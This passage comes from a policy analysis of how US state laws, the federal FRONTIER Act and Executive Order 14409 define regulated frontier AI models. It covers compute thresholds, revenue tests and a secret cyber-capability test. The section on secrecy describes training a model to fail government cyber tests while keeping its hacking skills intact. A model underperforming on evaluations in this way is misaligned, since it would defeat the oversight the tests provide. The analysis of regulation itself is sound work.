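The original Act calculated "compute cost" from the average published price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, and counted only the final training run. Whether a model was covered would therefore have depended heavily on market prices. On chips that complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The model would be covered at $2 an hour, when the run costs about $139 million, but not at $1 an hour, when it costs about $69 million. With the floor removed, a model above 10^26 operations stays covered however cheap computing becomes.

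Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that replacing the compute-based company test with a revenue test had the opposite effect for some developers, narrowing the group with additional duties. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors, spent $300 million on a training run and had no sales would have been a "large developer" under the original Act, but is an ordinary frontier developer under the amended one unless it has affiliates with enough revenue.

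### What dropping distillation changes

The original Act defined "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". At $2 per chip-hour, the $5 million cost floor corresponds to about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the provision covered even distilled models trained with less than a twenty-fifth of the ordinary compute threshold.

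This provision mostly did not cover start-ups that copied a leading model cheaply, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling one model would have made a frontier model but had no duties. The provision mainly affected large laboratories that released smaller versions of their own models.

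Those laboratories gained from the amendment. One might train a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then use 2 × 10^25 to train a student from scratch on the teacher's answers. At $2 per chip-hour, the student would cost about $28 million, well above the old floor. The original Act would have required the laboratory to have a safety protocol and safeguards before deploying the student. Under the amended Act, the student is not a frontier model because its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. If the laboratory keeps the teacher private and sells only the student, it does not have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when a company makes a frontier model available to others. If the laboratory is a large frontier developer, it would still have to cover the teacher in its framework and assess the risks of using it internally.

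Two small models with the same abilities could also have different legal status because of how the laboratory made them. If the laboratory makes the student by removing parts of the teacher and training what remains, the work looks like a material modification of an existing foundation model. The teacher's original training would then count, putting the student above the threshold.

There were reasons to drop the provision besides easing the burden on companies. A regulator would have had to show that the student's capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to the teacher's, a standard the Act did not explain. The provision also covered only models distilled from one that met the main size test, so it did not cover a student distilled from another student.

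New York's amended definitions of "foundation model", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" match California's almost word for word. The New York law still has its own limits on scope. It covers only frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there. One section penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. The Act defines only "large frontier developer", but the heading and the rest of the section make the intended meaning fairly clear.

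### Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It uses the same three-part definition of a foundation model, the same 10^26 threshold (which also counts later modifications), and the same $500 million revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

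Illinois's wording differs in two small ways. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model with enough computing power, and omits California's reference to what the developer "intends to use". It is therefore less clear how the definition applies to an unfinished training run, since a model that has used only 10^25 operations so far is not yet a frontier model. Illinois also does not count giving others a model mainly for "researching" it as deployment, while California and New York make that exception only for developing or evaluating a model. A company that shared an unreleased model with university researchers for general study would therefore have a stronger argument in Illinois that it did not yet owe a transparency report.

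Apart from these points, a company can classify a model once for all three states, but the resulting duties can differ. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first U.S. law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. California defines this group in the same way but does not require the audits.

The states' definitions could also diverge. Each state has written 10^26 into its own statute, so if California's legislature accepts a recommendation to change the number, New York and Illinois will keep 10^26 until their own legislatures act. Both states require officials to suggest updates in regular reports, but New York's first report is not due until 2028 and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

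### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad federal bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which appears to describe this draft, reports that the bill would have required developers to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models and to undergo audits by federally licensed organizations. Some in the industry objected to the audits and the data-sharing requirements.

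On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the earlier draft. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

The sponsors' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) uses the states' definitions of a foundation model and a frontier model with small changes, mainly to connect them to interstate or foreign commerce. The compute total again includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the bill replaces "other material modifications" with "other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's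 weights. That definition makes sense for deciding when a developer must publish a new report, but it makes little sense for counting operations, because releasing weights uses no training compute.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers more cyberattacks than the states' definitions do. It includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, so a model that helps a human attacker could qualify. Under the state definitions, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or is evading control. The bill also treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, while the states require death or bodily injury.

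A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the 10^26 threshold and the bill's revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. The official would have to review all of them at least every two years, and a change could not take effect until 180 days after publication. The official could easily exempt weaker models as computing becomes cheaper, but could not use this power to cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if better algorithms gave it a dangerous ability.

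This limit conflicts with the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary must set the threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. Greater efficiency could be a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do that. The limit benefits developers because they can be certain that an agency will not bring more models under the law by lowering the threshold.

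The bill would also displace much of the state legislation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the federal number would matter far more than the states' identical one, and California's annual review would have little effect.

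### The revenue test

The compute threshold already excludes almost every small company, because few can pay for 10^26 operations. The revenue test is a second filter that spares young laboratories with wealthy investors but few customers, and nonprofit developers with little income. According to SB 53's findings, the aim is to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue also roughly indicates whether a company can afford a safety team and outside evaluators, and how many people use its products.

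The objection is that a developer's low revenue does not make its model safer. A laboratory with 40 employees and no sales could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and it might have fewer people checking for this than a large company. The legislature conceded in the same findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law.

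Defenders can reply that the compute threshold, rather than the revenue test, excludes most small firms. A start-up that fine-tunes a model with 10^23 operations would have no duties under SB 53 even without the revenue test, so the broad form of the objection is about the compute threshold. Companies above 10^26 operations but below the revenue threshold are exempt only from the heavier duties. They must still publish transparency reports, disclose critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

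This reply works well for start-ups but less well for rich laboratories without revenue, which can afford to write a safety framework. The duties that still apply to them carry no civil penalty in California or New York. The test also responds slowly to growth. A developer whose revenue rises from $300 million in one year to $3 billion in the next does not become a large frontier developer until the year after that.

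The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test to address this. It uses both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, assessed at the start of every month. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large ones would also need a framework and an annual compliance audit, and very large ones would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a frontier developer of any size if its model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

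The two approaches classify some companies differently. Each company in this table has trained one foundation model above 10^26.

| Hypothetical company | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratory with no revenue and $3 billion of AI spending over three years | Not large | Not large |
| Laboratory with $200 million in revenue last year and $3 billion of AI spending over three years | Not large | Large |
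| Retailer with $2 billion in revenue last year and $200 million of AI spending over three years | Large | Not large |
| Laboratory with no revenue, controlled by a technology company with $100 billion in revenue last year and $50 billion of AI spending over three years | Large | Very large, if the parent counts as an affiliate |

The federal test comes closer to identifying companies seriously engaged in frontier development, since it includes the second laboratory and leaves out the retailer. But it still treats the first laboratory as an ordinary frontier developer, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending requirements. A test based on spending alone would include the first laboratory.

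The condition in the last row results from the bill's definition of "affiliate", which refers to control "through an intermediary". The state laws cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the federal wording would omit a parent that owned the laboratory directly, leaving the laboratory with no revenue to count. The sponsors presumably did not intend this and could correct it by adding "directly".

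## Executive Order 14409 and the "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates the category "covered frontier model" and bases it on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning its ability at tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The order contains no compute figure, unlike the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. It imposes no duties on developers of these models, but invites them to give the government access before a wider release.

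### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

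The agencies must use the benchmarking process to determine a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

"Such a determination" most naturally refers to setting the threshold. In a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, reads the order as also letting the NSA decide whether each model qualifies. The part of section 3 on individual models mentions only "the Federal Government". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right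 to see the assessment of its own model.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
- help the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", and that release may come well before the public gets the model. For example, a developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October could let the government test it from 1 September. The order sets no minimum time between the banks' access and public release.

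An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump called off its signing a few hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to his adviser David Sacks, the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying their releases.

Section 3(c) bars reading the section to authorize a mandatory license or approval requirement. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports.

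Early access is meant to give defenders time. Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos model could discover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company delayed publication and gave a preview to 150 key players in cyber defense, hoping they could repair the flaws before criminals or foreign governments found them. The order sets up a standing procedure for similar early access. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The category therefore includes models that could help defenders as well as attackers.

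### A test of one kind of ability

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The order specifies what the test must measure and who sets the threshold, but gives no score, example or description of how capable a model must be to qualify.

The 2023 order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" listed three dangers, including cyberattack. The 2026 order counts only cyberattack. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify on that basis. A small model distilled from a stronger one could qualify if it was good enough at breaking into computers, even with a hundredth of the compute that the state laws require. The order also refers to an "AI model" without requiring broad training or general use, so its wording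 could cover a system built only for hacking.

Testing a model's cyber skill directly avoids relying on compute as a proxy, but a developer cannot do this until the model is at least partly trained. The result also depends on the testers' methods. A model that fails to break into a network when it can only write text may succeed once testers connect it to a programming environment and let it try repeatedly.

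The order does not specify which of these conditions the NSA should use or whether testers should switch off a model's safeguards. The 2023 definition, by contrast, covered a dangerous model even if its developer had added safeguards. The order also does not address later versions, so it is unclear whether a covered model needs a new assessment after a company fine-tunes it to write better marketing copy, for example.

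The threshold may be precise to the NSA, but a developer that has not seen it has only the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" to go on. For that developer, the test works like a standard whose meaning officials decide later.

### What happened at the August deadline

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reports that a White House official confirmed the framework's completion without giving details. Neither report establishes whether the NSA had set the threshold by then.

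Axios describes the threshold as classified, but the order does not classify the framework. The official told Axios that although some material was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. At a meeting in early August, the White House showed companies the final document but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

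Public information about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives their account, which differs from the order in several ways.

| | Text of the order | Framework, according to Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that count | Advanced cyber capabilities | "State-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
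| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Officials involved | The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting others | Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review |
| When to share a model | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |

If this account is accurate, the framework returns to the usual research and industry meaning of "frontier", which compares a model with others. "State-of-the-art" describes a model's rank, so a model with dangerous cyber skills might stop qualifying once better ones appeared. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons, which the order's cyber test does not cover. The sources said the framework does not clearly define either phrase, and in September one source described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you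 know what I mean".

The framework leaves a large gap by excluding open models. If two models had the same cyber capabilities, it would cover only the one whose developer kept the weights private. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that this also leaves out advanced Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Joseph Hoefer of the consulting firm Monument Advocacy called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never the right tool for Chinese models. Even if the framework included open models, Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

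The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, as CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the matters still unresolved on 13 October. The administration does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

### Why a voluntary scheme can use a vague category

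A vague category does less harm in a voluntary scheme than in a law with penalties. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that misjudges its status risks a fine, so it needs a definition it can apply itself. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer that is unsure can ask the government. If it wrongly assumes its model is below the threshold, the government may lose a chance to test the model, but the developer isn't fined. Courts expect a law that punishes people to give fair notice of what it forbids, but this doesn't apply to section 3 of the order because it forbids nothing.

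The NSA can also revise its threshold as models and defenses improve, without waiting for Congress or holding a public consultation.

Semafor reported industry concern that companies the White House had not briefed might stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it. The Congressional Research Service says that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria could be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

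Koopman objects that developers can decline to provide access to their models but can't decline the label. The order appears to let the NSA classify a model without its developer's consent, and it provides no appeal. It attaches no penalty to the classification, so the consequences depend on how officials, customers and investors use it. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once enough companies join, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

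The government's actions in June 2026 made that pressure more credible. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) identifies the model as Fable and says OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the government for using export-control law against Anthropic without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had apparently prompted the suspension.

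The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the order in effect established an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The events in June are weaker evidence about the order than these critics suggest, because the government acted against Anthropic under a different law and before the framework was complete. But those events give developers good reason to doubt that they can refuse a review without consequences. If officials used the NSA's classification to justify restrictions like those on Anthropic, the category would need to be defined as clearly as a criminal offense.

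### Whether the threshold should be secret

The White House has given little public explanation for withholding the framework. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else. Still, there are reasonable arguments for keeping at least the test secret.

If the NSA published its test tasks, a company that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail them while leaving its other hacking skills intact. A company has less reason to do this if it can decline the review. Published tasks might also end up in training data by accident, and a model could then pass by remembering the answers.

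A public test could also help attackers. Realistic tasks might involve unpatched software flaws or techniques that the government knows how to detect. Even a detailed description of the threshold could show a foreign intelligence service which attacks American officials considered hardest to stop.

These arguments apply mainly to the tasks and the detailed scoring. They do not justify the government hiding whether the framework covers open models, who reviews a submission, or how a developer can ask for a second assessment. An examination board can publish its syllabus and explain its grades while keeping next year's questions secret. Similarly, the NSA could describe the broad skills it tests and give each developer reasons for its result.

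The main drawback of secrecy is that developers cannot classify their own models. Ropes & Gray notes that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment process usual for federal standards. A company might therefore have to ask the government about every new model, or guess. A foreign developer that asks must also submit its model to an American intelligence agency, which could raise security concerns in its home country.

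Outsiders also cannot check whether the NSA treats companies consistently. If it classified one laboratory's model as covered but not a rival's similar model, customers and researchers could not tell whether the difference reflected a real gap in cyber capability, a testing error or favoritism. With a compute threshold, they could at least estimate both models' training compute from public information. Officials with security clearances could review the NSA's decisions, but the order does not require an independent review.

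Large companies may gain an advantage from having seen the document. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the document, and that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors enforceable federal rules, also objected on the public's behalf: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

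### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not appear to specify which models it covers. The long extracts in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* commit companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits, but contain no definition or threshold.

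Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI, so the title does not narrow the scope either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that a separate executive order issued the same day called for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. The administration does not appear to have published one by early December.

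## Whether training compute identifies the models that matter

The EU AI Act, the state laws and Executive Order 14110 all use training compute to identify the models that need special attention. A law can use a compute threshold to select models for closer review, or it can make the threshold the only test for which models carry the full set of legal duties. The evidence supports the first use far more than the second.

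### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler, makes the fullest case for using training compute to identify the models that matter. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how models trained with more compute make smaller errors when predicting text. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model tends to be more useful to attackers, and more people tend to rely on it, so its failures do more damage. These links are only tendencies, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

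Their argument depends as much on convenience. A developer can easily estimate compute before training. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. A cloud company could confirm how many operations a customer used without seeing the model's design. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which is an acceptable result for the regulator.

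Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could require some safeguards as a precaution, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a developer may proceed with a risky activity.

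Outside verification is still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to check a total or detect undisclosed training runs.

Counting training compute is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the same work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. They also ask what would happen if models kept learning after release, since the total might then never stop rising. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reply that developers' totals usually differ by orders of magnitude, so most developers will know whether they exceed the threshold.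 That is a fair answer for most developers, but not for one at 9 × 10^25 operations that faces a penalty for miscounting.

Epoch AI has some evidence on how closely training compute correlates with ability. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, holding out each one in turn and estimating its compute from its scores. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The largest listed error was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute.

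An average error of about two is small compared with the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26. Compute therefore sorted these models fairly well into broad classes, but it would do little to distinguish two models just on either side of a threshold. The test also favored compute, because Epoch fitted its curves only to models that used compute relatively efficiently and excluded reasoning models, for which it thought the relationship might be different.

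### How many models are above the thresholds

A compute threshold is useful only if it excludes most models. Epoch has listed 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level. It searched the leading developers' releases, the public leaderboards and the most-downloaded large open models. The list's newest models date from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher.

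Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have numerical estimates above 10^26 on the list. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. If that estimate is too low by the method's average error, the model used about 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

Two projections suggest that the number of models above compute thresholds will grow rapidly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that the world's AI compute will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. It assigns 30 to 40 percent of that compute to training models for release, then divides this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment,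 chip prices and training time, then estimates the sizes of other models from the historical distribution of sizes below the largest.

| Projection | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | About 10 to 80 |
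| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 |

The ranges are not comparable because Kumar and Manning give 90 percent intervals, while Epoch's lowest and highest figures come from deliberately extreme scenarios in which investment in the largest cluster either levels off at $30 billion or reaches about $1 trillion.

These numbers are not counts of the models a law would cover. Both projections use Epoch's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, and Epoch counts a base model and the later versions trained from it as one. But the numbers also include some models that will never be sold in the EU or the United States.

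The counts rise so fast because the thresholds are fixed while training runs keep growing. In Epoch's central scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, the largest run uses ten times as much compute as the record-holder from about eighteen months earlier.

Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that, on Epoch's projection, a compute threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. The criticism is sound, although the totals overstate the burden. They are cumulative, so they include models that developers will have withdrawn by then. Many of the models will also come from developers with several models above the threshold, and each developer can write one safety framework for all of its models.

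A threshold could instead rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 14 to 16 models a year through 2028 would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise the EU to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

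A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable and satisfy much of the demand to raise the EU's figure of 10^25. But a developer could not calculate the threshold from its own records, because the largest training run may be a competitor's secret, so a regulator would have to publish the current number. Models would also stop qualifying as the largest training runs grew, as they would under any test based on rank.

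### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep getting more capability from each operation by improving model designs, data and training methods. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level falls by a factor of about four each year. That figure combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware, which does not reduce the number of operations needed. Assuming chips deliver a third more operations per dollar each year, better algorithms reduce the operations needed by a factor of about three.

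If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's threshold. The result is sensitive to the rate. Over two years, an annual factor of three cuts the requirement to a ninth, while a factor of two would cut it to a quarter and a factor of four to a sixteenth.

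A fixed threshold can therefore become too broad and too narrow at the same time. It covers more and more models that are far behind the leading ones, while models below it gain abilities that only the leading models had when lawmakers set it. Lawmakers have to raise the threshold if they want it to keep tracking the leading models, but lower it if they want it to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability.

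Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that models just above it are harmless and falling costs that bring in companies with little money for compliance. They also mention how many people are trying to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself. They expect efficiency to improve gradually, so they think a regulator can adjust the threshold in time. This requires frequent reviews, because if efficiency triples each year, a threshold left unchanged for two years will be off by a factor of nine.

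### Reasoning at inference time

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Its scores on a difficult mathematics test rose as it spent more compute on each question, with no change to its parameters, but no law counts that compute toward a model's training total.

Ord roughly estimates that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing pretraining compute fivefold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, and a user then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four tenfold increases are equivalent to about 625 times as much pretraining compute, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

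Inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. With many techniques, extra inference eventually stops helping, although OpenAI showed its later o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This limit does little to reduce cybersecurity risk, because an attacker can test whether an exploit works. Inference also costs money on every use, so Ord expects a downloaded model that needs a lot of it to be less attractive to users and less dangerous.

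Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized compute thresholds in July 2024, two months before o1 was released. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that they ignore what happens at inference and assume a stable link between compute and capability that the evidence does not support. She also argued that more compute does not reliably mean more risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant problems but paid too little attention to what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them.

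Arnold and Bernardo reply that, for any fixed amount of inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. If so, training compute remains a reasonable way to rank models. This does not justify a fixed cutoff, because a model below it may still reach a dangerous level of capability with enough inference compute.

Adding inference compute to the threshold would create a different problem, because the law would cover the same model when a customer let it work for an hour but not when it answered at once. Ord points out that the law would then be regulating uses of a model instead of the model itself. He suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose later training allows them to benefit from heavy inference. This would cover the model in the example, but someone would have to decide which kinds of training qualify. In Ansari's reading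 of the literature, researchers agree that training thresholds are still useful for early screening but cannot be used to regulate what happens after training.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Models such as o1 acquire their reasoning ability largely through reinforcement learning, which has changed how much pretraining a leading model needs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers previously used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. With the new methods, they could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a developer cuts pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and keeps later training at $2 million, which reduces the total to about a ninth with no loss of overall performance.

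GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, according to Epoch. It still did better on many useful tasks. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

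OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, so Epoch's conclusion is an informed estimate. If it is right, a threshold set between the two models would have covered only the weaker one. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI also considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

The EU and the American states count reinforcement learning toward total training compute. But the total gives every operation equal weight, although an operation used for reinforcement learning may now add much more ability than one used for pretraining.

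Defenders of compute thresholds have changed their advice about which compute to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute and at most about 14 percent. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of the whole budget. In a 2025 study for the EU, Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They acknowledge that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

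Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that expensive pretraining has kept the number of leading developers small and their progress fairly predictable. If other methods permanently replaced it, more companies could reach the frontier by more varied routes. The European Commission could still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but it would first have to know which model to examine, and in practice it relies largely on the threshold for that. The think tank CERRE (2025) makes a related objection, that the AI Act moved away from technological neutrality when it adopted a threshold based on a single measure.

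The change may be temporary. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need more compute than GPT-4.5. At the rate it was growing, spending on reinforcement learning would become a large part of the whole budget within little more than a year. Total training compute would then start to rise again, and the threshold would recover some of its accuracy. Epoch also noted that this might not happen, for example if good training data and tasks ran short.

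### Distillation and small models

Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability, because the compute used to train the student model may not reflect the compute used to train its teacher. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's small reasoning models, though they do not establish how OpenAI made them. Within a few months of o1's release, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it unlikely that the mini models used 10^26 operations.

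The main reply is that a student model has to learn from a teacher model. If the teacher was above the threshold, its developer should already have tested it and reported its abilities, so the government would know about the ability before it reached smaller models. That is enough for a law meant to warn officials, but not for one meant to put safeguards on every model with the ability. The warning may also be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance.

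Arnold and Bernardo would treat derived models differently depending on the legal duty. A developer could use one set of paperwork for a group of similar models, but rules against particular dangers would also apply to distilled versions. A statute that followed this approach would need more than one definition of a covered model.

### A first filter or a whole definition

Defenders of compute thresholds often reply to critics that a threshold is only a first filter, but this reply answers some criticisms better than others.

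| Criticism | If compute is a first filter | If compute is the whole definition |
|---|---|---|
| It catches harmless models | The developer files a notice and runs tests, which can release the model from further duties | The developer carries every duty until lawmakers change the number |
| It misses dangerous models | Nobody examines the model unless the law has another way to bring it in | The law does not apply to the model |
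| The total is hard to calculate near the line | A mistaken notice costs little | A counting error can decide whether the developer owes a penalty |
| The number goes out of date | Tests can correct for a threshold that is too low, but not for one that is too high | Both kinds of error remain until lawmakers act |

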